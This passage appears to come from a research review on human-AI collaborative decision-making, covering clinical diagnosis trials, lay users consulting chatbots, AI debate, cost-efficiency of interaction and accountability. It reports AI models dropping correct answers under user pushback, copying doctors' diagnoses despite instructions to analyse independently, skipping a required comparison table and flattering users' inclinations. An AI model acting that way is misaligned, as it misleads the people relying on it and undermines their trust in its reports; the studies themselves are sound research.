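Both workflows beat the usual sources, but neither beat the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the two workflows could be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI-second group also improved on these items, as scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

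It is unclear how much of this came from conversation. The 75% and 82% figures compare the same doctors before and after, and no group reviewed its answers without the AI. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group sent nothing beyond the required input. All 14 still changed something in their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, and usually the comparison table, without discussing either.

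Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. The two trials used the same cases and scoring, and unaided doctors scored about the same in both, as did the AI alone. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The doctors also worked from the same written case as the AI system, so they had no examination findings of their own to contribute.

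*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compares two workflows. Diagnostic accuracy rose substantially both when doctors consulted the AI after reaching their own diagnosis and when they used it while reasoning. However, five junior specialists used the first workflow and residents used the second, so any difference between the workflows could come from differences between the two groups of doctors.

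### When the person has to describe the case

A patient at home does have information that the AI lacks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill. Each person decided which of five levels of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions on which they based the choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

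The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which was about 43% of the time overall. The conversations show where information the models had was lost before people gave their final answers.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
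|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models' answers also varied with small differences in wording. Two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the model's advice was to lie down in a dark room for one and to seek emergency care for the other.

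The second loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Even after talking to the model, participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad, and did only slightly better than someone picking at random from what it had said.

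The drop from 94.9% to below 34.5% overstates how much conversation reduces accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favours longer lists. More importantly, the models working alone received the complete scenario, written and checked by doctors. Sick people have no such text to paste, so they could not get the 94.9% accuracy by letting a model work alone. The comparison with the control group is more useful to them, and it gives no reason to prefer the models tested. Bean and colleagues did not record participants' first answers, so we can't tell how many abandoned a correct idea during the conversation. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

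Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about results from the simulated physician that Noorani and colleagues used to test prediction sets over several rounds.

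In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar loss on school and university questions, and a benefit that partly offset it. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from a standard AI test and had people answer them after talking with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants answered alone first, while others went straight to the AI. The main analysis covers 650 people, who earned a small bonus for each right answer.

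On the mathematics questions, people who used GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People who used the weaker model were no less accurate than that model alone. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to two opposing effects. People leave out parts of the question or the answer options when they describe it, which hurts both models. They also catch some of the AI's mistakes, and the weaker model makes more of them. Averaged over the subject areas, the gap in accuracy between the two models was 25 percentage points when they worked alone, 9 points when people went straight to the AI, and 5 points when people answered on their own first.

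People who answered first may have shown a smaller gap because they gave more weight to their own view, which would protect them from a weak AI but reduce the benefit they got from a strong one. However, the gap alone does not show how they reached their answers.

The score for the AI alone also depends on how researchers ask the question. The difference in accuracy between a model and people using it averaged 21 points when the model had to reply with a single letter, but 10 points when it could answer freely. Researchers who use the single-letter score as their benchmark could therefore find complementarity where they would find none using the free-answer score.

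### Reading both sides of an argument

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that people can judge questions they could not answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each question offered one true and one false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They selected participants so that about half in each condition started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

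Participants chose a statement, saw the AI's arguments, and chose again. In the debate condition, they read three short turns from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for either the true statement or the false one.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
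| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the first rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing again after the debate would have raised the group's accuracy by almost nine points on average. The percentages are consistent with 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after among 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67% for the final accuracy. The final gap of about nine points between the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance with groups of this size.

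The discussions that followed the debates are the most direct evidence on whether more exchange helps. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both results are compatible with no effect. Carro and colleagues also calculated what groups would have decided by voting after the debate without discussion. A majority vote would have been right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%, up from 43.1% and 45.8% before the debate. The voting figures are for group decisions and the discussion figures are for individuals, so they are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that discussion improves on a simple vote.

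These people had no private information, and nobody could produce a third answer because there were only two statements to choose from. The debaters argued for assigned sides, so there is no score for the AI alone. Other AI models answered the same questions without a debate, and GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time. Anyone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask GPT-5.2. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody can check whether the AI is honest, and for those questions a protocol may be worth having even if it is less accurate than an AI that happens to be trustworthy.

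None of the main experiments meets all the conditions for settling whether exchange improves decisions.

| Experiment | Could the final answer differ from both first answers? | Did the person know something the AI did not? | Score for the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Yes | No, both had the same written case | 87% |
| Bean and colleagues | Yes | Yes, until they typed it | 94.9% for conditions, with the full scenario |
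| Chang and colleagues | Yes, usually four options | Only parts of the question they had not typed | Reported for each subject |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | None for the debaters |

They also didn't randomly assign people to shorter or longer conversations with the same AI. A person who sends more messages may be more careful or have a harder case, so comparing long and short conversations within one of these experiments wouldn't show whether a longer exchange improves the decision either.

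### Models that abandon right answers

A longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to change a correct answer. In *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 17 language models answered medical exam questions and published clinical cases. Each model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, rather than seeing all the options at once as it normally would. If it chose correctly, the next message suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. This continued until it switched or the options ran out.

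Small risks add up in such a sequence. Suppose a model makes the first choice correctly in 95 of 100 cases, then keeps the right answer 90% of the time when someone suggests an alternative. After two more suggestions, it is still right in 95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77 cases. If it would have been right in 85 cases when shown all the options together, the conversation leads to eight fewer correct answers. On each of the three question sets, at least 14 of the 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options together.

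The models were worse at maintaining that no suggestion was right than at defending a right answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues removed the correct answer, so the model should have kept answering "none of the above". On questions from the American medical licensing exam, presenting the options one by one lowered the average rate of correct refusals by 32.4 points, about twice the 16.4-point drop for right answers. On the published clinical cases, GPT-5.2, one of the two commercial models tested, lost 2.3 points when defending right answers but 29.5 points when it had to reject every suggestion.

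Switching helps when the new suggestion is correct, but the models often could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Models that had first answered "none of the above" switched to both kinds at nearly the same rates, which reached 50%. A radiologist who asks such a model "could it be an abscess?" learns little from a yes. In the main test, every new suggestion was wrong, so switching could only do harm. No people took part in the study. Real users are sometimes right, so the overall effect of talking to them could be less harmful or even positive.

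Everett and colleagues found that models adapted to the user in conversations with real doctors. They instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, and compared 29 cases from each workflow to check whether it did. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% when they were already in the conversation. Complete overlap in recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the published version of the study, also reports that the system left out the comparison table in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first.

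This kind of copying makes agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is equally likely to be right or wrong, and an independent AI would list it 70% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the doctor is right from 50% to 88%. Now suppose the AI copies the doctor's diagnosis half the time and otherwise works independently. It agrees with right diagnoses 85% of the time and with wrong ones 55% of the time. Agreement now raises the probability only to 61%, so a doctor who does not know about the copying will be far too confident.

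Instructions can reduce this tendency. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer. The model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions and 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement and change its answer only for a good reason. Instructions to agree with and support the user lowered accuracy to 8.7%.

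Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions, and another 198 use them for feedback on emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Which version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether the more accurate version would have led to better factual decisions. But it suggests that user ratings are a poor way to choose a model for factual decisions.

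### People who accept wrong answers

A long exchange with a model is not evidence that someone has checked its answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a model's replies while 77 people ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers recorded participants' clicks, scrolling and typing, and checked whether the errors appeared in the final work. People who carried over few errors tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking the reply. Some who carried over many hesitated, asked the model a follow-up question, and then accepted the error. These are correlations, so they do not show that follow-up questions cause mistakes.

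The consultancy condition of Carro and colleagues shows why a persuasive AI is a problem even if average accuracy stays the same. The AI defended the true statement in about half of the cases and the false one in the rest. If it had persuaded everybody, accuracy would have been about 50%, close to the actual result. So we cannot tell from the average whether the arguments had no effect or a strong effect in both directions.

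In Carro and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, consultancy corrected some errors but created more. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges whose instructions included a correct general belief, and rose from 11% to 21% among those with a mistaken belief. These judges were AI models, and people may react differently.

Several advisers can add pressure to agree. Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants advice from one, three or five AI advisers, one after another. Each adviser was a simple decision model that was right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people followed wrong advice more often. A single dissenting adviser reduced this pressure, while wide disagreement confused people and made them use the advice less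 well.

If the advisers had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they all came from one model trained on the same cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. People who treat such advisers as independent count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with a shadow on an X-ray. People in the experiment could not question the advisers, so it does not show whether doing so would have helped them find the errors.

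Conformity can also undo the benefit of a debate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. When the judges were identical models, those in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7%. When the models differed, the rates were 18.7% for right answers and 25.8% for wrong ones. Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did no comparable damage among the human judges, but their groups did not have to agree.

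### Advice that does not change the choice

People may also enjoy a conversation with an AI and rate it highly without it affecting their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and an anti-malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. One participant could win the prize, so the choice had real consequences.

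The average donation was £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was significant, although a reduction of as much as £10 from talking with the AI cannot be ruled out. Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice as much more convincing and higher in quality than the human advisers' advice.

The AI may have had little effect because it adapted its advice to the person. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. It affirmed the person's inclination in 87% of conversations and never challenged it outright, while human advisers affirmed it in 47%.

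The donation task allows almost any final answer, and only the person deciding knows how much the money matters to them. But there is no correct donation, so an unchanged decision is neither a success nor a failure, and the AI's accuracy on its own can't be measured for comparison. The experiment shows that people can find advice persuasive without acting differently, but conversation may still help with a diagnosis, where the doctor wants to know if her first answer was wrong.

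### Features that may separate gains from harms

No experiment has varied the features of a conversation one at a time, so the case for any particular design rests on inference from studies that differ in many ways. The best-supported feature is probably an AI opinion formed before the AI sees the person's answer. The overlap that Everett and colleagues found shows how much can be lost when the AI sees the answer first, and that telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer does not ensure independence. A hospital could instead have the software analyse the patient's record in a separate session and store the result before the doctor's answer is added to the conversation.

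The doctor should also record her first answer, mainly because without it nobody can tell whether the exchange corrected her or misled her. It is less clear that recording it improves the decision. Doctors in the AI-first workflow did at least as well as those who answered first, and earlier experiments on making people commit before seeing advice had mixed results. If the software records her answer but withholds it from the AI at first, the hospital can measure the effect of the exchange without giving the AI an answer to copy.

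Showing where the parties differ also looks promising. Relative to unaided doctors, the system that laid out where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed did better than the ordinary chatbot in the earlier trial. People who read two opposing arguments became more accurate, while those who heard only one side did not. A single dissenting adviser also made people less likely to follow a wrong majority. Ma and colleagues' results with structured deliberation also suggest that showing differences helps. But the conditions in each of these comparisons also differed in something else, such as the participants, the amount of text or the number of advisers.

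Showing disagreements is of little use if the AI never received the important facts. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted in complete cases, while members of the public who consulted chatbots often left out symptoms. If a written record exists, the AI can read it and use the conversation to fill in what the record lacks. Otherwise, the AI would have to ask for the missing symptoms systematically, as a doctor does when taking a history.

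Finally, the AI has to respond to new evidence without giving in to repetition. If a radiologist says the patient had flu last week, the AI should reconsider what the fever means, but it should not do so if she only repeats "abscess". Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions draw this distinction and made the model much better at resisting false claims. However, the simulated user in that test was arguing against correct answers, so the result does not show whether the instructions would make the model too slow to accept a valid correction.

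## What a richer exchange costs and who answers for the decision

Recording a first answer, comparing it with the AI's and discussing the differences all take time, and a doctor who spends five more minutes on one patient has five fewer for the next. Ferrario and colleagues object that the definition of complementarity leaves out this time. A human-AI pair meets the definition whether it prevents one error in a thousand cases or one in five, and whether that takes ten seconds or half an hour per case. They want researchers to aim for efficient complementarity, in which the gain justifies the time it takes.

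### Weighing the gain against the time

Ferrario and colleagues first define the gross gain, which is how far the pair's loss falls below that of the better single party:

Δ = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(team)

This is positive exactly when the pair achieves complementarity. They then subtract the cost of the interaction, c, which may be in minutes, staff hours or money:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here λ is the smallest reduction in loss that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Complementarity is efficient when the net gain is positive, that is, when Δ/c > λ.

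In the running example of 100 scans, the AI alone makes 20 errors, and the radiologist makes 18 when she chooses between its answers and her own. Suppose she takes 3 minutes per scan to read it and choose, or 7 minutes in total if she discusses it with the AI, and that these discussions reduce the errors to 16. The hospital will spend up to 180 minutes of her time to prevent one error, so λ is 1/180 of an error per minute. The last column shows the deferral rule that sends her only the 50 blurred scans, again at 3 minutes each.

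| Per 100 scans | One-round choice | Discussion | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors** | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| **Gross gain over the AI alone** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Radiologist's time** | 300 min | 700 min | 150 min |
| **Cost, converted into errors** | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| **Net gain** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

All three protocols pass the test, but the discussion has a smaller net gain than the one-round choice. It takes 400 more minutes and prevents two more errors, which is 200 minutes per error and more than the hospital is willing to spend. So a protocol can be efficient by this definition and still be a worse choice than a shorter one. Deferral does so well partly because the example assumes that the hospital already knows who is better at which kind of scan. The table doesn't include the work of finding that out.

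Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set λ. An institution can take it from an existing policy, such as a rule that an extra minute of expert review must reduce errors by a stated amount. It can borrow from a field that makes similar trade-offs, such as health economics, which sets a price for a year of healthy life. Or it can consult experts, affected people and oversight bodies, and document their reasons. Ferrario and colleagues expect high-risk institutions such as hospitals to set a high λ because they treat interaction as a heavy burden. A high λ makes sense where staff time is scarce, but high stakes should lower it, because it is worth taking more time to prevent a more harmful error.

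They also describe an imaginary forensic laboratory where richer exchange would not be worthwhile. An examiner and a speaker recognition tool compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects, and their conclusions already match in most cases. Further rounds would improve accuracy only slightly, but the examiner would have to document each one well enough to withstand cross-examination, which would delay investigations and court hearings.

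### Measured decision times

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, by Ma and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison of a long exchange with one-round advice, in an experiment on graduate admissions. The median decision took 23 seconds without AI, 33 seconds with a recommendation and an explanation, and 236 seconds with deliberation, although the typical conversation had only two rounds. People were right 59.8% of the time with deliberation and 52.4% with the explained recommendation, so deliberation took roughly 46 more minutes for each additional right answer. People who deliberated with the AI were not significantly more accurate than people working alone, so the experiment does not establish complementarity, even though the AI was right in only half of the cases.

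The longer process did not seem much harder to participants. Their ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though they were less satisfied with deliberation than with deciding alone. But each participant made only four decisions, and someone who worked this way all day might find it more tiring.

The extra time was proportionally smaller for doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians written cases requiring decisions about tests and treatment. Those who could use GPT-4 spent about two minutes more per case (802 seconds against 690) and scored 6.5 points higher after statistical adjustment. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adds that each extra minute was associated with 0.6 more points,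 so the extra time probably explains only about one point of the difference. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it (43.0%). The pairs therefore show no gross gain over the better single party, and the measure of efficient complementarity does not apply to them. But for a hospital unwilling to let GPT-4 manage patients alone, the relevant comparison is with unaided doctors, and it would still want to know whether the 6.5-point improvement is worth the extra two minutes.

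Access to a chatbot does not always slow doctors down. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in the earlier trial on diagnosis took 519 seconds per case with a language model and 565 without one, a difference that was not significant. Simple suggestions can save time. In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, a model that helped choose the settings for CT scans reduced reading time by 12% for a radiologist and 14% for a resident, the only two readers in the study.

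Deferral could save more time, because the person never sees some of the cases. But if the cases left for a hospital's radiologists are the slow ones, the hospital might save less time in practice than calculations like those of Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

A demanding protocol can also change how carefully people check advice. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites a 2023 study which argues that people who accept wrong advice are partly making a strategic choice, weighing the effort of checking it against the ease of accepting it. If so, a protocol that makes checking harder could increase over-reliance. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works and reports that explanations helped groups resist wrong advice but slowed their decisions. Questions and feedback meant to encourage reflection often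 lowered performance because they took more effort.

The burden may also fall more heavily on junior group members. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups in which an AI system raised counterarguments or acted as a mediator. Junior members' average rating of time pressure rose from 3.92 to 4.50 with counterarguments and 4.92 with mediation. Senior members' average rating rose less, from 3.26 to 3.64 and 3.50. Ratings varied widely among both junior and senior members, so these differences could be due to chance.

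### Equal standing for the person and the AI

Agreement protocols apply the same rules to both parties, and the last number stated becomes the joint output, whoever stated it. Noorani and colleagues object that the person and the AI are not equals, because only the person is accountable for the decision and its consequences. The person also decides whether to consult the AI at all, how far to trust it and when to stop. Their protocol therefore places requirements only on the AI's lists.

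A defender of agreement protocols could reply that they treat the two parties as equals only in weighing evidence. A doctor and a model might agree on a 62% chance of disease, and the doctor would still decide whether to operate. This answers part of the objection, but if the software continues until the two agree, a busy doctor may give in just to finish. It seems better to let her stop whenever she wants, even though the theorems then no longer guarantee agreement.

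### Answers that neither party first proposed

Suppose the radiologist first wrote "cyst" and the AI's output was "metastasis". After several rounds she submits "abscess", which turns out to be wrong. If she had chosen between the two first answers, we could tell from the record whose prediction was wrong. But "abscess" might have come from her remark about a fever, a question the AI asked, or both. Ferrario and colleagues follow the usual convention that the person remains accountable for the final decision. She therefore has to explain the error, but blaming her may be unfair if she couldn't check a claim that changed her mind.

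A log of the exchange helps if it is detailed enough. It has to include both first answers and every revision, and sometimes also the reasons for a revision. In Ma and colleagues' system, for example, the AI updates its opinion on each part of a case by the formula

new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is a score for the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI counts an applicant's grades as +10 and the person counts them as −2. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the AI's new opinion is +4. A log that showed only the move from +10 to +4 would not reveal whether the argument was strong or the AI was unsure to begin with. Of the 48 people who used the system, 13 said they did not know why or how it updated.

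Even a complete log cannot show whether the radiologist would have thought of an abscess without the AI. It also cannot settle who was at fault, because that depends on a rule about what the AI should have done. Noorani and colleagues let the user choose that rule, and they check whether the AI followed it after the conversation, once they know the true answer. Suppose the AI's first list omits the right diagnosis, and the radiologist then drops it from hers. The AI caused harm if the rule protects every diagnosis on her current list, but not if it protects only those she has kept for two rounds in a row.

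The same log therefore supports opposite verdicts, so the hospital has to choose the rule in advance. Whoever chooses the rule and decides how often the AI system may break it arguably shares responsibility for the errors those choices allow.

### The reporting checklist

Patients and regulators rarely see the exchange. Ferrario and colleagues argue that these outsiders have good reason to accept a human-AI pair's answer when it comes from a reliable process, and that past complementarity is one piece of evidence for reliability. Complementarity is not essential, because a person who always follows an AI that never errs is reliable without it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make it a compliance target, and propose a checklist of 14 items that institutions should document, grouped here by subject.

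| Subject | What to document |
|---|---|
| **Use** | The intended uses and their limits; the interaction protocol, including how to handle disagreement; who may use the system and how they are trained |
| **Performance** | The losses of the person, the AI and the pair; the size and stability of any gain; results for relevant subgroups |
| **Cost** | The cost of the interaction and how the institution estimated it; the net gain, the value of λ, how the institution set it and when it will review it |
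| **Standards** | When uncertainty triggers human review; why the target and data suit the decision; why the chosen definition of fairness is appropriate |
| **Upkeep** | Versions and re-evaluation after changes; monitoring, incident reports and responsibility; fairness audits |

Ferrario and colleagues see the same approach in the European Union's AI Act, which emphasises monitoring after deployment, technical documentation and managing changes. In their checklist, they ask institutions to assign responsibility, but they do not say how to divide it when an answer emerges from an exchange.

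### Averages that hide losses

The checklist includes results for subgroups because a pair can achieve complementarity overall while doing worse for some patients. Suppose 20 of the 100 scans in the running example come from children.

| Errors | 80 adults | 20 children | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist alone** | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| **AI alone** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Discussion** | 10 | 6 | 16 |

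Discussion between the radiologist and the AI is more accurate overall than either alone, but on 20 children's scans it led to 6 errors, compared with 3 for the radiologist alone. Perhaps the AI was trained mainly on adult scans and she gives its advice the same weight for every patient. The hospital could have her read children's scans without the AI, but it would need many more cases first, because a difference this small could easily be chance.

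A longer exchange may help people notice such problems. The AI in Ma and colleagues' experiment added 11 percentage points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated with it, 15 identified biases in its opinions. One asked why an applicant's country should matter. Most did not raise the issue, so conversation cannot replace comparing error rates between groups.

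Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* describes research that found the effects of AI assistance varied among radiologists. An average improvement therefore does not guarantee that a particular radiologist will benefit.

### Results that do not last

Any measured gain is specific to the version of the AI tested and to the users' level of experience. Suppose an update reduces the AI's errors from 20 to 12 per 100 scans, and errors after discussion fall from 16 to 14. The pair has improved but lost complementarity, and the hospital is now paying for a discussion that leads to two more errors per 100 scans than the AI makes alone. An update can also change which cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who has learned to distrust it on blurred scans may then override answers that have become reliable.

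Most of the interface design studies that Samu and colleagues reviewed lasted only one session, so they could not detect such changes. In long-term field research cited in the review, frequent updates weakened users' trust even when performance remained acceptable.

Short studies can also underestimate a protocol that people need time to learn. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with deliberation tended to rise over the four cases, although the trend fell just short of statistical significance. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. In the model, an algorithm chooses what information a person considers. It can select information the person already understands, or more useful information that the person must first learn to interpret. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions,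 the more often it should choose the information that the person must learn to interpret.

Suppose a doctor makes 80 correct decisions per 100 cases with a familiar test. With a new test, she makes 65 in the first 100 cases and 90 in every 100 after that. After 200 cases, the familiar test still leads by 160 correct decisions to 155, but after 300, the new test leads by 245 to 240.
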